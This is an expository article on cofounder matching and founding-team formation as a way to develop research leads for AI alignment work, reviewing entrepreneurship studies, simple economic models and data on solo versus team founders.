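# Cofounder matching and team formation as a way to develop founders and research leads

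## What cofounder matching is and why alignment research has an interest in it

Cofounder matching is any organised process that helps people find someone to found an organisation with. Most of it serves technology start-ups, whose would-be founders often don't know anyone who is both suitable and ready to start. It is also relevant to alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, because the field has many newcomers and few people able to lead them.

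A cofounder is a member of a founding team, the two or more people who start an organisation together and share responsibility for it from the outset. Business scholars usually add ownership to the definition. *Entrepreneurial Team Formation* (Lazar, Miron-Spektor and colleagues, 2020), a review of 69 articles from four decades of research, defines an entrepreneurial team as two or more people who pursue a new business idea, help to manage the resulting venture and share its ownership. A non-profit research group has no shares to divide, so its definition of a cofounder rests on shared responsibility. Under either definition, even the first employee is a cofounder only if they also have a say in what the organisation is for.

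A cofounder's contribution varies with the venture. A researcher interviewed in KU News' *Entrepreneurs need partners unless solo founder has broad and deep experience* lists experience, contacts, legitimacy with outsiders, and a check on bad decisions. The example of a missing check is Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, who died with his passengers when the company's Titan submersible imploded in 2023. One disaster is not enough evidence to tell how often cofounders stop each other from making bad decisions.

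### How founding teams usually arise

Most people who found an organisation with somebody else already know that person well. *The Structure of Founding Teams* (Ruef, Aldrich and Carter, 2003) used a telephone survey of 64,622 people in the United States, conducted between July 1998 and January 2000, to find those who were trying to start a business. The sample therefore includes efforts that later failed, which studies of established companies miss. Of 816 start-up efforts, 395 had a single founder and 312 had two. Among the 421 teams, 53 percent included a married or cohabiting couple, 18 percent included other relatives and 15 percent included business associates.

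Friends are more common among cofounders in other data. Noam Wasserman, who studies start-up founders, reports in the lecture *Founder's Dilemmas* that 43 percent of the teams in his records consisted of friends, and that friends and family together made up more than half. The telephone survey probably found a smaller share of friends because it covered different kinds of business. Some 45 percent of its ventures were in retail, wholesale or personal services, where it is not unusual for a couple to run the firm.

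Ruef and colleagues also compared the teams they observed with those that would arise if founders mixed at random. Leaving couples aside, single-sex teams were about five times as likely as mixed ones. Ethnically uniform teams were 27 times as common as chance would produce, even after the researchers allowed for family ties. About two thirds of the teams spanned more than one occupation, but random mixing would have produced roughly as much variety, and the larger teams were more alike in occupation than chance would make them. So there was little sign that founders sought partners with different skills. The measure is crude, however, because it has only four occupational groups, and an engineer and a lawyer would both count as professionals.

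Lazar and colleagues find two main strategies for choosing cofounders in the literature. Some founders choose people they like and resemble, while others look for complementary skills, meaning different skills that the venture needs in combination. Some use both strategies, at once or in turn. Whichever strategy they use, founders tend to search within their existing networks. None of the articles in the review found founders choosing partners at random from an open pool, and several found them choosing within local clusters of people who already had ties to one another.

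A local search can fail even when a good partner exists somewhere. In the American survey, women and people from manual occupations started alone more often than expected from their numbers. Ruef and colleagues attribute this mainly to scarcity: people prefer partners like themselves, and someone in a minority among founders has fewer of them within reach. An organiser who gathers people from many places can reduce that kind of scarcity.

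### Three forms of organised matching

The simplest form of cofounder matching is an online directory. On *Co-Founder Matching*, a free service from the well-known start-up investor Y Combinator, users write a profile, look through others that fit their preferences and invite someone to connect. If that person accepts, the two have a match. Y Combinator counts more than 100,000 matches, but a match is only an agreement to talk, and the two people must still find out whether they can work together.

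The organisers of a residential cohort select individuals, bring them together for weeks or months, and encourage them to try out partners before they commit. Entrepreneurs First, for example, admits people with or without an idea, takes them on a weekend retreat and advises them on whom to pair with and how to test a potential cofounder. Antler, an investor active in many countries, runs similar programmes. The usual test is a trial project, a short piece of joint work that shows each person how the other handles a deadline or a disagreement. If it goes badly, both can try somebody else in the cohort.

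In an incubator, the organisers also supply the idea. They research what new organisations the world could use, recruit people who might run them, and pair those people around a particular proposal. The best-known example is Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps to start non-profits. Founders don't need their own plan, so more people can take part. But for a research organisation, not requiring a plan gives up a lot, because choosing what to work on is a large part of leading research. An incubator can give a pair its first research agenda, but the pair will have to revise it when the early experiments fail.

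The cohort and the incubator are both matching programmes: they admit individuals and help them form founding teams. An accelerator typically gives mentoring and early money to ventures that already have founders. The distinction matters when programmes report their results, because an accelerator can choose among teams that have already stayed together for some time, whereas a matching programme has to select people who may never have met. A stranger team is a founding team in which at least two members did not know each other before they set out to found a venture.

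### Research leads and the reported shortage

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls an AI system misaligned if it aims to do things that people do not want it to. The alignment problem is how to prevent this by technical means. Some researchers work on it by running experiments on existing models, others by reasoning mathematically about future systems. In both kinds of work, 80,000 Hours distinguishes contributors, who mainly carry out research, from research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction.

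A research lead is a researcher who can set a research direction, supervise others and take responsibility for the results. The role can be broad. In its job advertisement *Research Lead* (2026), the Californian non-profit FAR.AI sought someone to develop a research agenda, build and lead the team to carry it out, mentor technical staff, and still write code and run experiments. The lead could also direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers, and FAR.AI would judge the work by whether AI companies and governments changed what they do.

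People usually take years to reach that level. According to 80,000 Hours, a four-to-six-year doctorate is close to the default route, mainly because doctoral students practise setting and carrying out their own research agenda. Others start as contributors and move up, and at some large laboratories the two roles are no longer clearly separate.

Organisations in the field report that they have too few people who can lead. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new alignment researchers, heard in 23 interviews in late 2025 that senior people able to supervise juniors were scarce. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reached the same conclusion from about three years of published material on hiring, but relied heavily on what MATS has published, so the two sources are not fully independent. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, from 80,000 Hours, describes a struggle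 to fill senior management and operations posts too, some of which may not require judgement about which experiments to run. Zurek found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders.

An introduction service would be enough if the field had plenty of research leads who lacked only a partner. The more ambitious proposal is that pairing people who could not lead alone produces teams that can. One partner might have good judgement about which questions matter but not know how to run a group, and the other might have managed engineers for ten years without ever choosing a research question. Together they might do a research lead's job, and the field would not have to wait for either of them to learn the other half.

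Matching gives the field an additional lead only if neither partner could have led a group alone. If one of them could have, the pair may still do good work and be happier working together, but the field has gained no lead. If both could have, pairing them may even turn two possible research groups into one. Any claim for the proposal therefore needs an account of what these people would have done without the match.

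### Combining, sorting and teaching

Pairing might help in three ways, and only one of them makes anybody a better researcher or manager.

Cofounder matching might *combine* skills that people already have. A team with one member who judges research well and another who manages well has both skills from the first day, although neither has become more skilled. This works only if the work can be divided between them. A manager who cannot tell a promising result from a dead end may guide staff poorly, however good the partner's judgement is, unless the two confer constantly.

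Matching might *sort* people into better combinations than they would find for themselves. Suppose Ann and Bea judge research well but cannot manage, while Carl and Dev manage well but cannot judge research. If Ann founds with her friend Bea, and Carl with his friend Dev, neither team can lead research. If Ann founds with Carl and Bea with Dev, both teams may be able to, even though nobody has learned a new skill. The habits that Ruef and colleagues documented suggest there could be such gains, since people who choose spouses, friends and others like themselves will sometimes pass over a more useful partner. But founding with a spouse or friend has advantages too, and an organiser who breaks up a comfortable pair may lose trust that better-matched skills cannot replace.

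Or pairing might *teach* each partner something lasting. After two years beside Carl, Ann may have learned to plan a project and give honest feedback, so that she could lead a group without him. Some evidence suggests that people pick up at least the readiness to found from those around them. Melanie Wallskog found that people were about 8 percent more likely to become entrepreneurs when the share of their coworkers with recent experience of entrepreneurship was one standard deviation (roughly ten percentage points) higher. That effect is modest and concerns the decision to start a business, so people may pick up the ambition from a colleague without learning how to do the job well.

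Each of these effects requires a different comparison. To measure the gain from combining, one would compare the pair with its members working alone. To measure sorting, one would compare the pair with the pairings its members would otherwise have had. To measure teaching, one would compare someone who has been through a partnership with a similar person who has not, preferably on work that doesn't involve the partner.

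Strictly speaking, a partnership develops talent only when one partner teaches the other. This matters if the partnership ends. If Ann and Carl only combined their skills and Carl leaves after a year, Ann is no closer to being a research lead, and the staff they hired have nobody to manage them. If she has learned from him, the field still has Ann as a lead and may gain Carl as a second.

Some learning falls between these cases. Partners learn who understands what and who will deal with which problem. Psychologists call this shared knowledge transactive memory. The researchers quoted by Maryland Smith Research (2021) say that how cofounders find each other affects how well they build it. Transactive memory can make a pair much better over time, but most of it is no use to either partner in a new team.

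### What each kind of evidence can establish

Founders choose one another, which complicates nearly every comparison between teams. Able people may attract partners more easily, and teams would then outperform solo founders even if working together did nothing for them. A difference that comes from who joins a group, rather than from what the group does for them, is called a selection effect. Lazar and colleagues urge researchers to take selection effects far more seriously than they have.

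Theory can identify the conditions under which two people should do better than one, but not how often real pairs meet them. Company records on team size and skills can show which kinds of team tend to prosper, though selection effects could always explain the pattern instead. Records of departures show how long friends, former colleagues and strangers stay together, and so whether a team of strangers is likely to last long enough to be worth forming. Experiments that randomly assign people to teams can isolate the effect of the team itself, at least for the tasks and people studied. Matching programmes can document that strangers they introduced went on to found organisations, but can seldom show what the same people would have done otherwise. Attempts to pair founders in AI safety are the most relevant evidence, but there are few of them. Interviews with the field's employers can establish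 which people they struggle to find, but not whether two people could together fill a research lead's post.

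## Theory of what a second founder adds and how a good match is found

The economic case for a second founder comes from a theory about people who found alone. In *Entrepreneurship*, Lazear (2003) asked why some people start businesses while others who are just as able work for somebody else. He argued that a founder has to be competent at everything the business needs, while an employee can rely on one strong skill.

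### The weakest skill sets the limit

In Lazear's model, each person has two skills, x1 and x2. A specialist earns max(x1, x2), the value of the better skill, because the worse one doesn't matter for the job. A founder earns λ × min(x1, x2), so the worse skill limits their earnings. The multiplier λ is the market value of founding talent, which rises when founders are scarce. People start a business if it would earn them more than a job.

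Someone with skills of 5 and 5 earns 5 in a job and will found a company if λ is above 1. Someone with skills of 8 and 2 has the same total but earns 8 in a job, so won't found one unless λ is above 4. Lazear's own example is two students with the same total score on the SAT, the American university admissions test. He expects the one with 600 on each part to be more likely to found a company than the one with 800 and 400.

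Lazear points out that lopsided founders who hire somebody for their weak side must know that field well enough to judge the applicants. A gifted experimenter who has never managed anyone may hire a bad manager and take a year to notice. The same ignorance makes it hard to pick a good cofounder, so an organiser who can assess both skills may help.

Lazear tested the theory on the careers of about 5,000 graduates of Stanford's business school. Of the jobs people took after fewer than three earlier roles, 3 percent involved founding a business, compared with 29 percent of the jobs they took after more than 16. Age explains some of that gap, but the link remained after Lazear controlled for years of experience. Roles held before a job also predicted founding more than four times as strongly as roles held after it, which suggests that varied work helps prepare people to found businesses. The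 data provide little evidence about how well those businesses do.

Lazear did not model pairs, but his reasoning extends to them if each task goes to whichever partner does it better. As an invented example, suppose Ann has 8 for research judgement and 2 for management, while Carl has 2 and 8. If λ is 1 and we ignore the cost of working together for now, each produces 2 alone. Together they have 8 for both skills and produce 8, twice the total of 4 from their separate ventures. If Ann instead founds with Bea, who also has 8 and 2, the pair produces 2, less than the 4 they would produce apart.

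So pairing cannot supply a skill that neither partner has, and this matters more as a venture needs more skills. If the venture also needs fundraising, and Ann and Carl each have a skill level of 2 in it, they are back to producing 2. Lazear shows that each additional independent skill a business requires reduces the number of people who would choose to found one. A second founder only partly solves this problem, because a job like the one FAR.AI advertised requires more than two skills.

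The rule that the better partner sets the level is more realistic for some skills than for others. Two weak managers can split the work of managing, but two people who can't recognise a promising result gain much less from dividing the results between them. The pair also gets the benefit of Ann's 8 in judgement only if Carl defers to her.

The model also gives some reason to doubt that partners will teach each other. Lazear argues that someone who plans to found alone should work on their weakest skill first, because improving the stronger one adds nothing. Once Ann has Carl, she loses that incentive, because going from 2 to 4 in management would not raise their output. The partners in a well-matched pair may therefore become more lopsided in their skills over time. But the Stanford graduates reported an average of 2.4 roles in the businesses they founded and 1.2 in their other jobs, so founding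 does give people varied practice. An organiser who wanted both partners to become research leads could ask them to swap tasks now and then, though some of the work would be worse as a result.

### The cost of working together

Different skills are worth combining only if the gain exceeds the trouble of combining them. *Globalization and the Market for Teammates* (Lazear, 1998), an earlier paper on multinational firms, gives three conditions for a large gain: the teammates' skills do not overlap, those skills are relevant to the work, and the teammates can communicate. A researcher and an opera singer, for example, have different skills, but not ones relevant to the same work.

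Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, treat the trade-off more generally. They assume that workers start with equal ability and that making a product requires completing every task in a long series. People who take on fewer tasks get better at them, as a surgeon does by operating often, so output per member rises with team size, n. But larger teams suffer more from shirking, members who hold out for a bigger share, and misunderstandings. If B(n) is the benefit per member and C(n) is the coordination cost, the best team size is where an extra member would add as much to C as to B.

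Coordination effort rises quickly as founders are added, partly because each new founder adds a relationship with every existing one. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about managing software projects, Brooks (1975) observed that if every part of a job must be coordinated with every other part, the effort for n parts grows as n(n−1)/2. Two founders have one relationship to maintain, three have three, and four have six. Employees can avoid much of this by reporting to a manager. Founders who share responsibility for the whole organisation can't do so as easily, because any two of them may disagree about its direction.

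The invented figures below show how the gains might peak at two or three people. The second founder brings the main missing skill, the third adds another useful one, and the fourth mostly duplicates skills the team already has.

| Founders | Relationships | Output before costs | Net output if each relationship costs 1 | Net output if each relationship costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
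| 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Total output is highest with three founders when relationships take little effort to maintain, and with two when they take a lot. Output per founder is highest with two in both cases, and a field short of able people should probably care more about output per founder than total output. Different assumed values would change the best number of founders. A venture that needed four rare skills, each held by a different person, might well justify four founders.

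Trust reduces the effort each working relationship takes. Becker and Murphy suggest that traditional families could divide their work so extensively because relatives who care about each other are less inclined to shirk or to grab a larger share. Friends who start a company together may have some of the same advantage, whereas strangers have to build trust while they work.

They also have to build up transactive memory, which Lazar, Miron-Spektor and colleagues describe in *Forming Entrepreneurial Teams* as a system for taking in, storing and retrieving information across several people. Suppose a funder changes its reporting rules. Ann and Carl both know that this is Carl's job, so he learns the details and she doesn't. When she needs them six months later, she knows to ask him. Each can then learn a smaller area in more depth. The system develops as people work together and see who is good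 at what. It can go wrong if, for example, the more confident partner ends up with the budget because neither has yet seen the other handle one.

Another alternative to pairing is to train one person to do both jobs. Becker and Murphy note that economists and lawyers can coordinate their research, but that coordination is easier when some economists also become lawyers. Joint training is less common in health economics because a medical degree takes much more investment. By the same reasoning, a cofounder is most valuable when the missing skill is slow to learn. If a good researcher could learn to run a team of five in six months, a management course might be a better choice than a cofounder. If research judgement takes most of a doctorate to acquire, a manager who lacks it has a stronger reason to look for a cofounder.

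### Why few partners offer both skill and rapport

The 2020 review by Lazar and colleagues describes two strategies for choosing a cofounder. *Interpersonal attraction* corresponds to the advantage of trust, and *resource seeking* corresponds to the advantage of complementary skills.

Attraction tends to produce teams that communicate well and trust each other, but whose skills overlap. Founders with the same expertise can struggle to decide who should hold which position. Resource seeking brings in a wider range of knowledge, but it is less certain that the partners want the same thing or can work together. In the disk-drive industry, firms whose founders had chosen each other only for expertise were less likely to grow beyond their first products. Some studies in the review also found higher turnover in teams whose members had different backgrounds.

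Teams that satisfy both criteria seem to do better. In the disk-drive industry, firms survived at a higher rate when their founders had shared values and goals and complementary knowledge. Similarly, a study of 1,407 pairs of cofounders found that lead founders saw more value in partners with several kinds of knowledge, especially when the two were of the same gender or a similar age. Both findings are correlations, and the second concerns founders' opinions of each other rather than their firms' performance. Lazar and colleagues have since tested the idea in a field experiment.

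In *Forming Entrepreneurial Teams*, Lazar and colleagues give several reasons why so few teams have both rapport and the right skills. People who are close to a founder and also have the skills the team needs may be rare. Founders find rapport among friends and family but have to look further afield for unfamiliar expertise. Those short of time and money also often choose cofounders by only one of the two criteria.

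Such a partner could be rare. Suppose a founder knows 50 people, of whom one in ten has the missing skill and one in ten would be easy to work with. (These figures are also invented.) If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is one half, without accounting for whether they would want to leave their jobs. The odds may be worse in practice, because people tend to befriend others in their own line of work.

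Some teams choose members first for liking and later for usefulness. Academic scientists, for example, often start a company with close colleagues and later, under pressure from investors, look for someone who knows the industry. Every documented switch of strategy in the 2020 review went in this direction, though that may only reflect how often researchers study universities. Switching late creates extra work because the team must redefine its roles and teach a newcomer how it works.

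The organisers of a cohort can admit people with different skills who are all ready to start, but they cannot tell from an application whether two particular people will get on. The participants then have to find that out by trying to work together.

### Finding a partner by trial

A founder can check some facts about a possible partner in advance, for example their publication record, but has to work with them to learn others, such as how they take bad news. Looking for a cofounder is therefore a search under uncertainty, and probability theory gives a rough idea of how long it should take. The numbers in the calculations below are invented.

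Suppose one pair in five is compatible, and a trial project reveals perfectly whether a pair is. The chance that four trials in a row fail to find a match is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so four trials find a match 59 percent of the time. Eight trials would raise this to 83 percent. If each trial took two weeks, four would take about two months and eight would take nearly four months. In a real cohort the odds may be worse for those still looking, because the easiest people to work with pair off first.

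Real trials also make mistakes. Two people may get through a pleasant fortnight without ever disagreeing about anything important, while a good pair may stumble because one of them was ill. Suppose, then, that a trial passes 90 percent of good pairs and 30 percent of bad ones. Starting with 100 pairs, of which 20 are good, the results look like this:

| Stage | Good pairs left | Bad pairs left | Chance that a remaining pair is good |
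|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After passing one trial | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| After passing two trials | 16.2 | 7.2 | 69% |

A pair that has passed one trial is still more likely to be bad than good, because most pairs were bad at the start. Failure is much stronger evidence, since only two of the 58 pairs that fail the first trial are good, or about 3 percent.

The jump to 69 percent depends on the second trial being independent of the first. Many of the same bad pairs would probably pass another short, friendly project, so a different kind of test would be more useful. Two would-be research leads might have to decide which of their favourite experiments to drop, or spend a week in which one of them has to tell a volunteer that the volunteer's work isn't good enough.

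Better selection can help nearly as much as a second trial. If an organiser's choice of participants and introductions raised the share of good pairs from 20 to 40 percent, a pair that passed one trial would be 67 percent likely to be good. Former colleagues may start with an even higher chance of being a good pair, because years of shared work amount to a long series of trials.

### When a breakup helps and when it hurts

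Most of the first pairings in this example should end. When a trial fails after two weeks, both people have lost two weeks and can then look for someone better. So a high breakup rate in a matching programme, before anyone has founded anything, could mean that people are testing each other honestly. A very low rate might even be a bad sign, if participants are staying with the first person they meet because they fear being left without a partner.

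Founders who put off a binding agreement can more easily leave a partner who turns out to be ineffective, but a partner may also take the idea and start a rival firm. *Contracting among Founders* (Hellmann and Thiele, 2015) models this choice. In the model, waiting becomes more attractive when there are serious doubts about the founders' skills, as there usually will be between strangers. Vesting, in which founders earn their shares gradually, reduces the problem. The founders of an alignment non-profit could instead agree in writing how long they will test the partnership, and who keeps the research agenda and the grant if they part.

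A breakup does much more harm after founding than before, even if it comes soon. Guenther, Oertel and Walgenbach (2016), in *It's all about Timing*, found that a founder's exit is especially dangerous to a firm's survival in its first years. A breakup can therefore provide information without doing much harm only if it happens before the organisation exists.

The effect of a founder's departure is hard to measure because founders often leave firms that are already in trouble. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by studying premature deaths in American start-ups. When an employee who had joined in the first year died, the firm was smaller for at least ten years. A founder's death reduced the firm's size by a similar amount and was more likely to close it. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026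 US Census working paper, also used founders' deaths and found that losing a founder leads other staff to leave, especially in older and larger start-ups, so a breakup can still do harm after the organisation has matured.

But a death can remove an excellent founder as easily as a poor one, while a breakup may remove someone who was doing harm. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx studied venture-backed firms, where investors sometimes replace a founder with an outside executive. In a simple comparison, firms that replaced a founder did worse, probably because struggling firms are the ones that make the change. Ewens and Marx then used changes in 14 American states' laws on whether employees may join a competitor, which altered the supply of outside executives. They found that replacement improved performance. So a late departure can do more good than harm if a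 better person is available, though a replacement may be especially hard to find in a field that is short of research leads.

The more a pair would lose in a late breakup, the more testing is worthwhile. Suppose a good pair gains 10 from founding and a bad pair loses 6. A pair that has passed one trial and founds immediately can expect to gain about 0.9. If it takes a second trial and founds only if it passes, it can expect about 1.8, after subtracting 1 for the trial. If a bad pair would lose only 1, founding immediately is better, with an expected gain of 3.7 rather than 2.7. People about to hire staff and accept a two-year grant should therefore test each other for longer than people about to spend a month on a prototype.

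Complementary pairs also lose the most when a cofounder leaves. If Carl leaves, Ann's venture falls from 8 to 2, unless she has learned some of his job. If two all-rounders with 5 and 5 had founded together, the one who stayed would still produce 5.

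## Company records on team size and the mix of skills

In theory, a second founder helps when the partners' skills complement each other and the partnership isn't too much trouble. Company records conflict on how often that happens. In one large survey, ventures with a single founder were more likely than those with teams to still be in business, but Y Combinator's list of its top companies includes almost no solo founders.

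### Survival among crowdfunded ventures

Greenberg and Mollick (2020), in *Sole Survivors*, surveyed people who had raised money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products and creative projects. Like the telephone survey by Ruef and colleagues, this one included ventures that later closed. They emailed 65,326 project creators, received 7,788 complete responses, and kept only those from people who had set up a company, partnership or non-profit. Their main analysis covers 3,526 ventures, of which 28 percent had one founder, 31 percent had two and 41 percent had three or more.

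The campaigns had begun between six months and six years before the survey. Before any adjustment for differences between the ventures, Greenberg and Mollick's regression results imply the following rates:

| Founders | Running as a for-profit business | Running as a non-profit or artistic venture | Closed or suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 24% | 8% |
| Two | 47% | 33% | 18% |
| Three or more | 46% | 36% | 17% |

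After Greenberg and Mollick controlled for industry, money raised, the founders' experience and the share of founders working full-time, solo founders' odds of running a for-profit business were still 2.6 times those of teams of three or more. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the chances of success. Without the controls, the odds ratio is 2.3, but solo founders were only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed (66 percent against 46 percent).

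Solo founders also reported slightly more revenue than pairs and about as much as larger teams. The difference from pairs was only about 0.2 points on a 12-band scale, so it matters less than the difference in survival.

But staying open is a weak measure of success for many of these ventures. On average, only about a quarter of a venture's founders worked on it full-time, and 45 percent of the ventures were in the arts. A solo founder can keep a small side business going for years without persuading anyone else that it is worth the effort. A team may close the same business because one member needs a salary, and that could be the right decision.

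The sample is also limited to people whose campaigns had raised money. Someone who designed a product, made the pitch and won over backers alone has already shown a wide range of skills. Greenberg and Mollick suggest that this breadth may explain their result, and call the study descriptive because founders choose whether to work alone.

Fewer solo founders were running non-profits, but this may be because fewer of them had set out to start one. The analysis pools all the ventures, so it cannot show whether non-profits with one founder last longer than those with two, which would be the more useful comparison for an alignment research group.

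### Investors and the most successful companies

When Y Combinator opened its matching service to the public, Li (2021) wrote that only four of its top 100 companies had arrived without a cofounder. This figure means little without knowing what share of all the companies Y Combinator had funded had solo founders, which Li did not give. If that share was 4 percent, solo founders reached the top 100 as often as teams did. If it was 20 percent, they were only one-sixth as likely to reach it.

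Even if solo founders did have a much smaller chance, this would be compatible with the Kickstarter survey, because a venture that stays small for six years counts as a survivor there but would never appear among Y Combinator's top companies. Getting that large often takes venture capital, and many venture capital firms have explicit policies against funding solo founders, according to *Do entrepreneurs really need a co-founder?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026). A researcher told KU News that investors may also wonder whether a founder is alone because nobody wanted to join.

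If investors avoid solo founders, those founders have less money and so grow more slowly, which then seems to justify avoiding them. Greenberg calls this a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy in an interview with Somers (*2 founders are not always better than 1*).

Carta manages ownership records for start-ups. Its report *Dynamic duos* (2026) shows that solo founders and pairs each started 36 percent of the companies formed in 2025. Pairs also closed 36 percent of that year's funding rounds, but solo founders closed 20 percent. Part of this gap probably comes from timing, because many companies that raised money in 2025 had started earlier, when fewer people founded alone. In 2019, solo founders started 23.7 percent of new companies, according to Walker and Shad's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025).

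Timing is a weaker explanation for the gap in money raised. Companies with solo founders received 14.7 percent of the cash raised in priced share rounds in 2024, well below even their 2019 share of new companies, though they may have asked for less. On Kickstarter, where the money comes from the public, solo founders raised more than pairs and no less than larger teams. So the fundraising disadvantage may be specific to venture capital.

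But investor preference is probably not the whole explanation. In *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, Carey (2026) analysed companies that incorporated through Stripe Atlas. Solo founders earned more at first, but by month 24 the top tenth of companies with several founders had 53 percent more revenue than the top tenth of those with one. The gap persisted after Carey accounted for investor funding. Among companies without outside investors, it shrank to 5 percent at the 99th percentile, so a few exceptional solo founders earned nearly as much as the best teams.

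Selection effects could bias these comparisons in either direction. Able founders may attract partners more easily, but other people take on a cofounder only because it seems expected. Travis Howell, who studies solo founders, told the W. P. Carey School of Business about one man who took on a cofounder after seeing that other founders in his shared office had partners. The two wanted different things from the company, and their breakup ended in court. Cases like that make teams look worse, even if a careful choice of partner would have helped.

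### What solo founders use instead of a cofounder

Howell and Hall, in *Lone genius or lonely fool?*, studied when founding alone works. They used data from Y Combinator and from Crunchbase, a large database of start-ups, and counted a company as successful if it was sold or listed on a stock market. Solo founders did worse than teams overall, but the gap was narrower for those with broad experience, deep experience or both. The W. P. Carey School of Business says that solo founders with both do as well as teams, but in their abstract Howell and Hall say only that such founders come closer.

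This fits Lazear's model, which implies that an engineer who has also managed projects needs a partner less than an engineer who has only written code. A matching programme may therefore give the least help to the alignment researchers its staff find most impressive.

Solo founders can also get help without sharing the company. *Going Alone or Together?* (Howell, Bingham and Hendricks, 2022), a study of 70 new ventures, found that successful solo founders relied on "cocreators". An earlier draft, *Solo vs. Co* (Howell and Bingham, 2019), covers 59 technology ventures from one metropolitan area in the southeastern United States, 33 of them with solo founders. Howell and Bingham interviewed the founders and recorded whether each venture had cofounders, early employees, an allied organisation, or a benefactor who helped for free, and whether the founders could build the product themselves. They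 then looked for combinations of these conditions that regularly went with high revenue.

Researchers found four routes to high revenue, each through a different kind of helper. Cofounders and early employees were enough only if the founders could also build the product. In one venture, three people from marketing tried to create software that none of them could write, and investors hesitated to back them. In another, a solo founder without technical experience hired a developer but could not give useful direction. The developer left in frustration, and the founder had to start the platform again.

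The company most like a research group did better. Its founder, an academic, won a large government grant, left the university and started the company alone to develop technology for drug discovery. The grant paid for a lead scientist, a cell-culture technician and a chief business officer, and the company performed well.

These examples suggest that a researcher with enough money can hire a manager more safely than a manager can hire someone for their research judgement. If so, a manager who wants to start a research group needs a cofounder more than a researcher does. The researcher may still prefer a cofounder, because some good managers would join only as equals and a new group may not have the money to hire anyone.

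The four routes are better treated as hypotheses than as tested results, because Howell and Bingham chose their conditions by comparing successful and unsuccessful solo founders and then used the same ventures to identify the routes. They also included a combination of conditions in the analysis even if only one venture had it. Walker and Shad's larger dataset offers some support for the idea that employees replace cofounders. The median solo founder hired a first employee after 399 days, compared with 480 days for teams.

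### When a technical team does better

Even when a founder needs a partner, the best partner is not always someone from another profession. Eesley, Hsu and Roberts (2017) summarise their survey of 2,007 firms started by alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *How Strategy and Industry Should Shape Your Choice of Co-Founders*. They classed a team as technical if all its founders worked mainly in science or engineering, and as diverse if the founders' roles also covered areas such as finance or sales. They counted a firm as successful if its owners made money from a stock-market listing or a merger.

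Diverse teams did better in competitive markets, where rivals can enter cheaply and copy ideas easily. Technical teams did better if they were developing something new and could work with established companies instead of competing with them for customers. For instance, a small biotechnology firm may be able to license its patented drug to a large company that already has a sales force. The small firm then has less need for a founder who can sell.

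Most alignment research groups look more like that biotechnology firm than like a business in a crowded market. They are trying to discover something new, and may depend on AI companies or universities for access to models and computing power. For such a group, a second strong researcher might be worth more than a cofounder from business. The two could still complement each other, as a theorist and an experimentalist would, even though both count as technical.

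In business, the established company supplies some of what a technical team lacks, such as sales. The comparison is weak here because an AI company that lets an outside group study its models does not usually manage the group's junior researchers. At least one founder or early employee still has to manage them. Some safety organisations also compete, for example by selling tests of AI models, and the MIT results would favour a more diverse founding team for them.

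Eesley and colleagues also argue that the initial mix of founders matters because later hires do not easily provide what the founders lack. Their evidence is that the founding team's make-up still predicts how the firm turns out, but this could also be because people who choose unsuitable partners go on to make other poor decisions. Later hires can also sometimes fill the gap, as in the case of the academic who hired a business officer.

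Across different settings, the average benefit of variety in teams seems small. *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams* (Kovács and Sels, 2025) cites two meta-analyses, which pool results from earlier studies. The first found that demographic differences had little consistent effect on team performance, while task-relevant differences improved it modestly, which fits Lazear's condition that the partners' different skills must be relevant to the work. The second found almost no overall relationship between variety in founding teams and the performance of their ventures. The paper also cites a large study of founding pairs in which differences between partners could increase employment growth but reduce survival.

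### Founders who think alike

Kovács and Sels studied political differences between cofounders by matching founders listed on Crunchbase with American voter registrations. They kept 1,125 start-ups from 2015 to 2023 in which every founder was a registered Democrat or Republican. Nearly all had two founders. In 285 of the start-ups, about 25 percent, the founders included both Democrats and Republicans.

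Random pairing of the Democrats and Republicans in the sample would have produced about 44 percent mixed teams, but the actual share was lower. Some of the difference arises because Democrats and Republicans tend to live in different places and work in different industries. Same-party teams were still more common than chance would predict after Kovács and Sels controlled for location, industry, age and gender. Ruef and colleagues had found similar clustering by sex and ethnicity, and founders seem to choose people who share their values as well.

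The politically mixed teams were more likely to close, even after Kovács and Sels controlled for funding. These teams also tended to raise less money and employ fewer people, though these results were less consistent. One founder interviewed for the study found frequent political debates with a cofounder draining, even though the two stayed friendly. Still, the study doesn't establish that political differences cause firms to close. For example, people who start a company with someone from the other party may have had fewer partners to choose from.

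Founders' preference for similar people may therefore have some practical value. An organiser who searches more widely for complementary skills will probably also introduce people whose values differ more. In alignment research, party membership may matter less than, say, views on whether a research group should accept money from the companies building the most capable models. Two potential founders can discuss that in an afternoon, ideally before starting a trial project.

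### The rise of solo founders and the effect of AI tools

A growing share of start-ups have a single founder, though estimates of that share vary widely. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) puts it at about 36 percent of start-ups founded in 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier and about double the level of ten years ago. CTech (2026) reports a lower figure from altshare, another company that tracks start-up ownership, but that figure has also almost doubled in four years.

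| Source | Ventures counted | Share with one founder |
|---|---|---|
| CTech | New start-ups in altshare's report for the second quarter of 2026 | Nearly 25% |
| Carta | Start-ups founded on Carta in 2025 | About 36% |
| Kovács and Sels | US ventures on Crunchbase founded from 2015 to 2023 | 60% |
| Carey | Corporations formed through Stripe Atlas so far in the second quarter of 2026 | 63% |

The sources differ partly because they count founders at different stages. According to Solo Founders' *Solo founder raises 50m from Kleiner Perkins and Founders Fund* (2026), Stripe counts them at incorporation and Carta counts them once fundraising starts. By then, some people who incorporated alone will have found a partner or given up.

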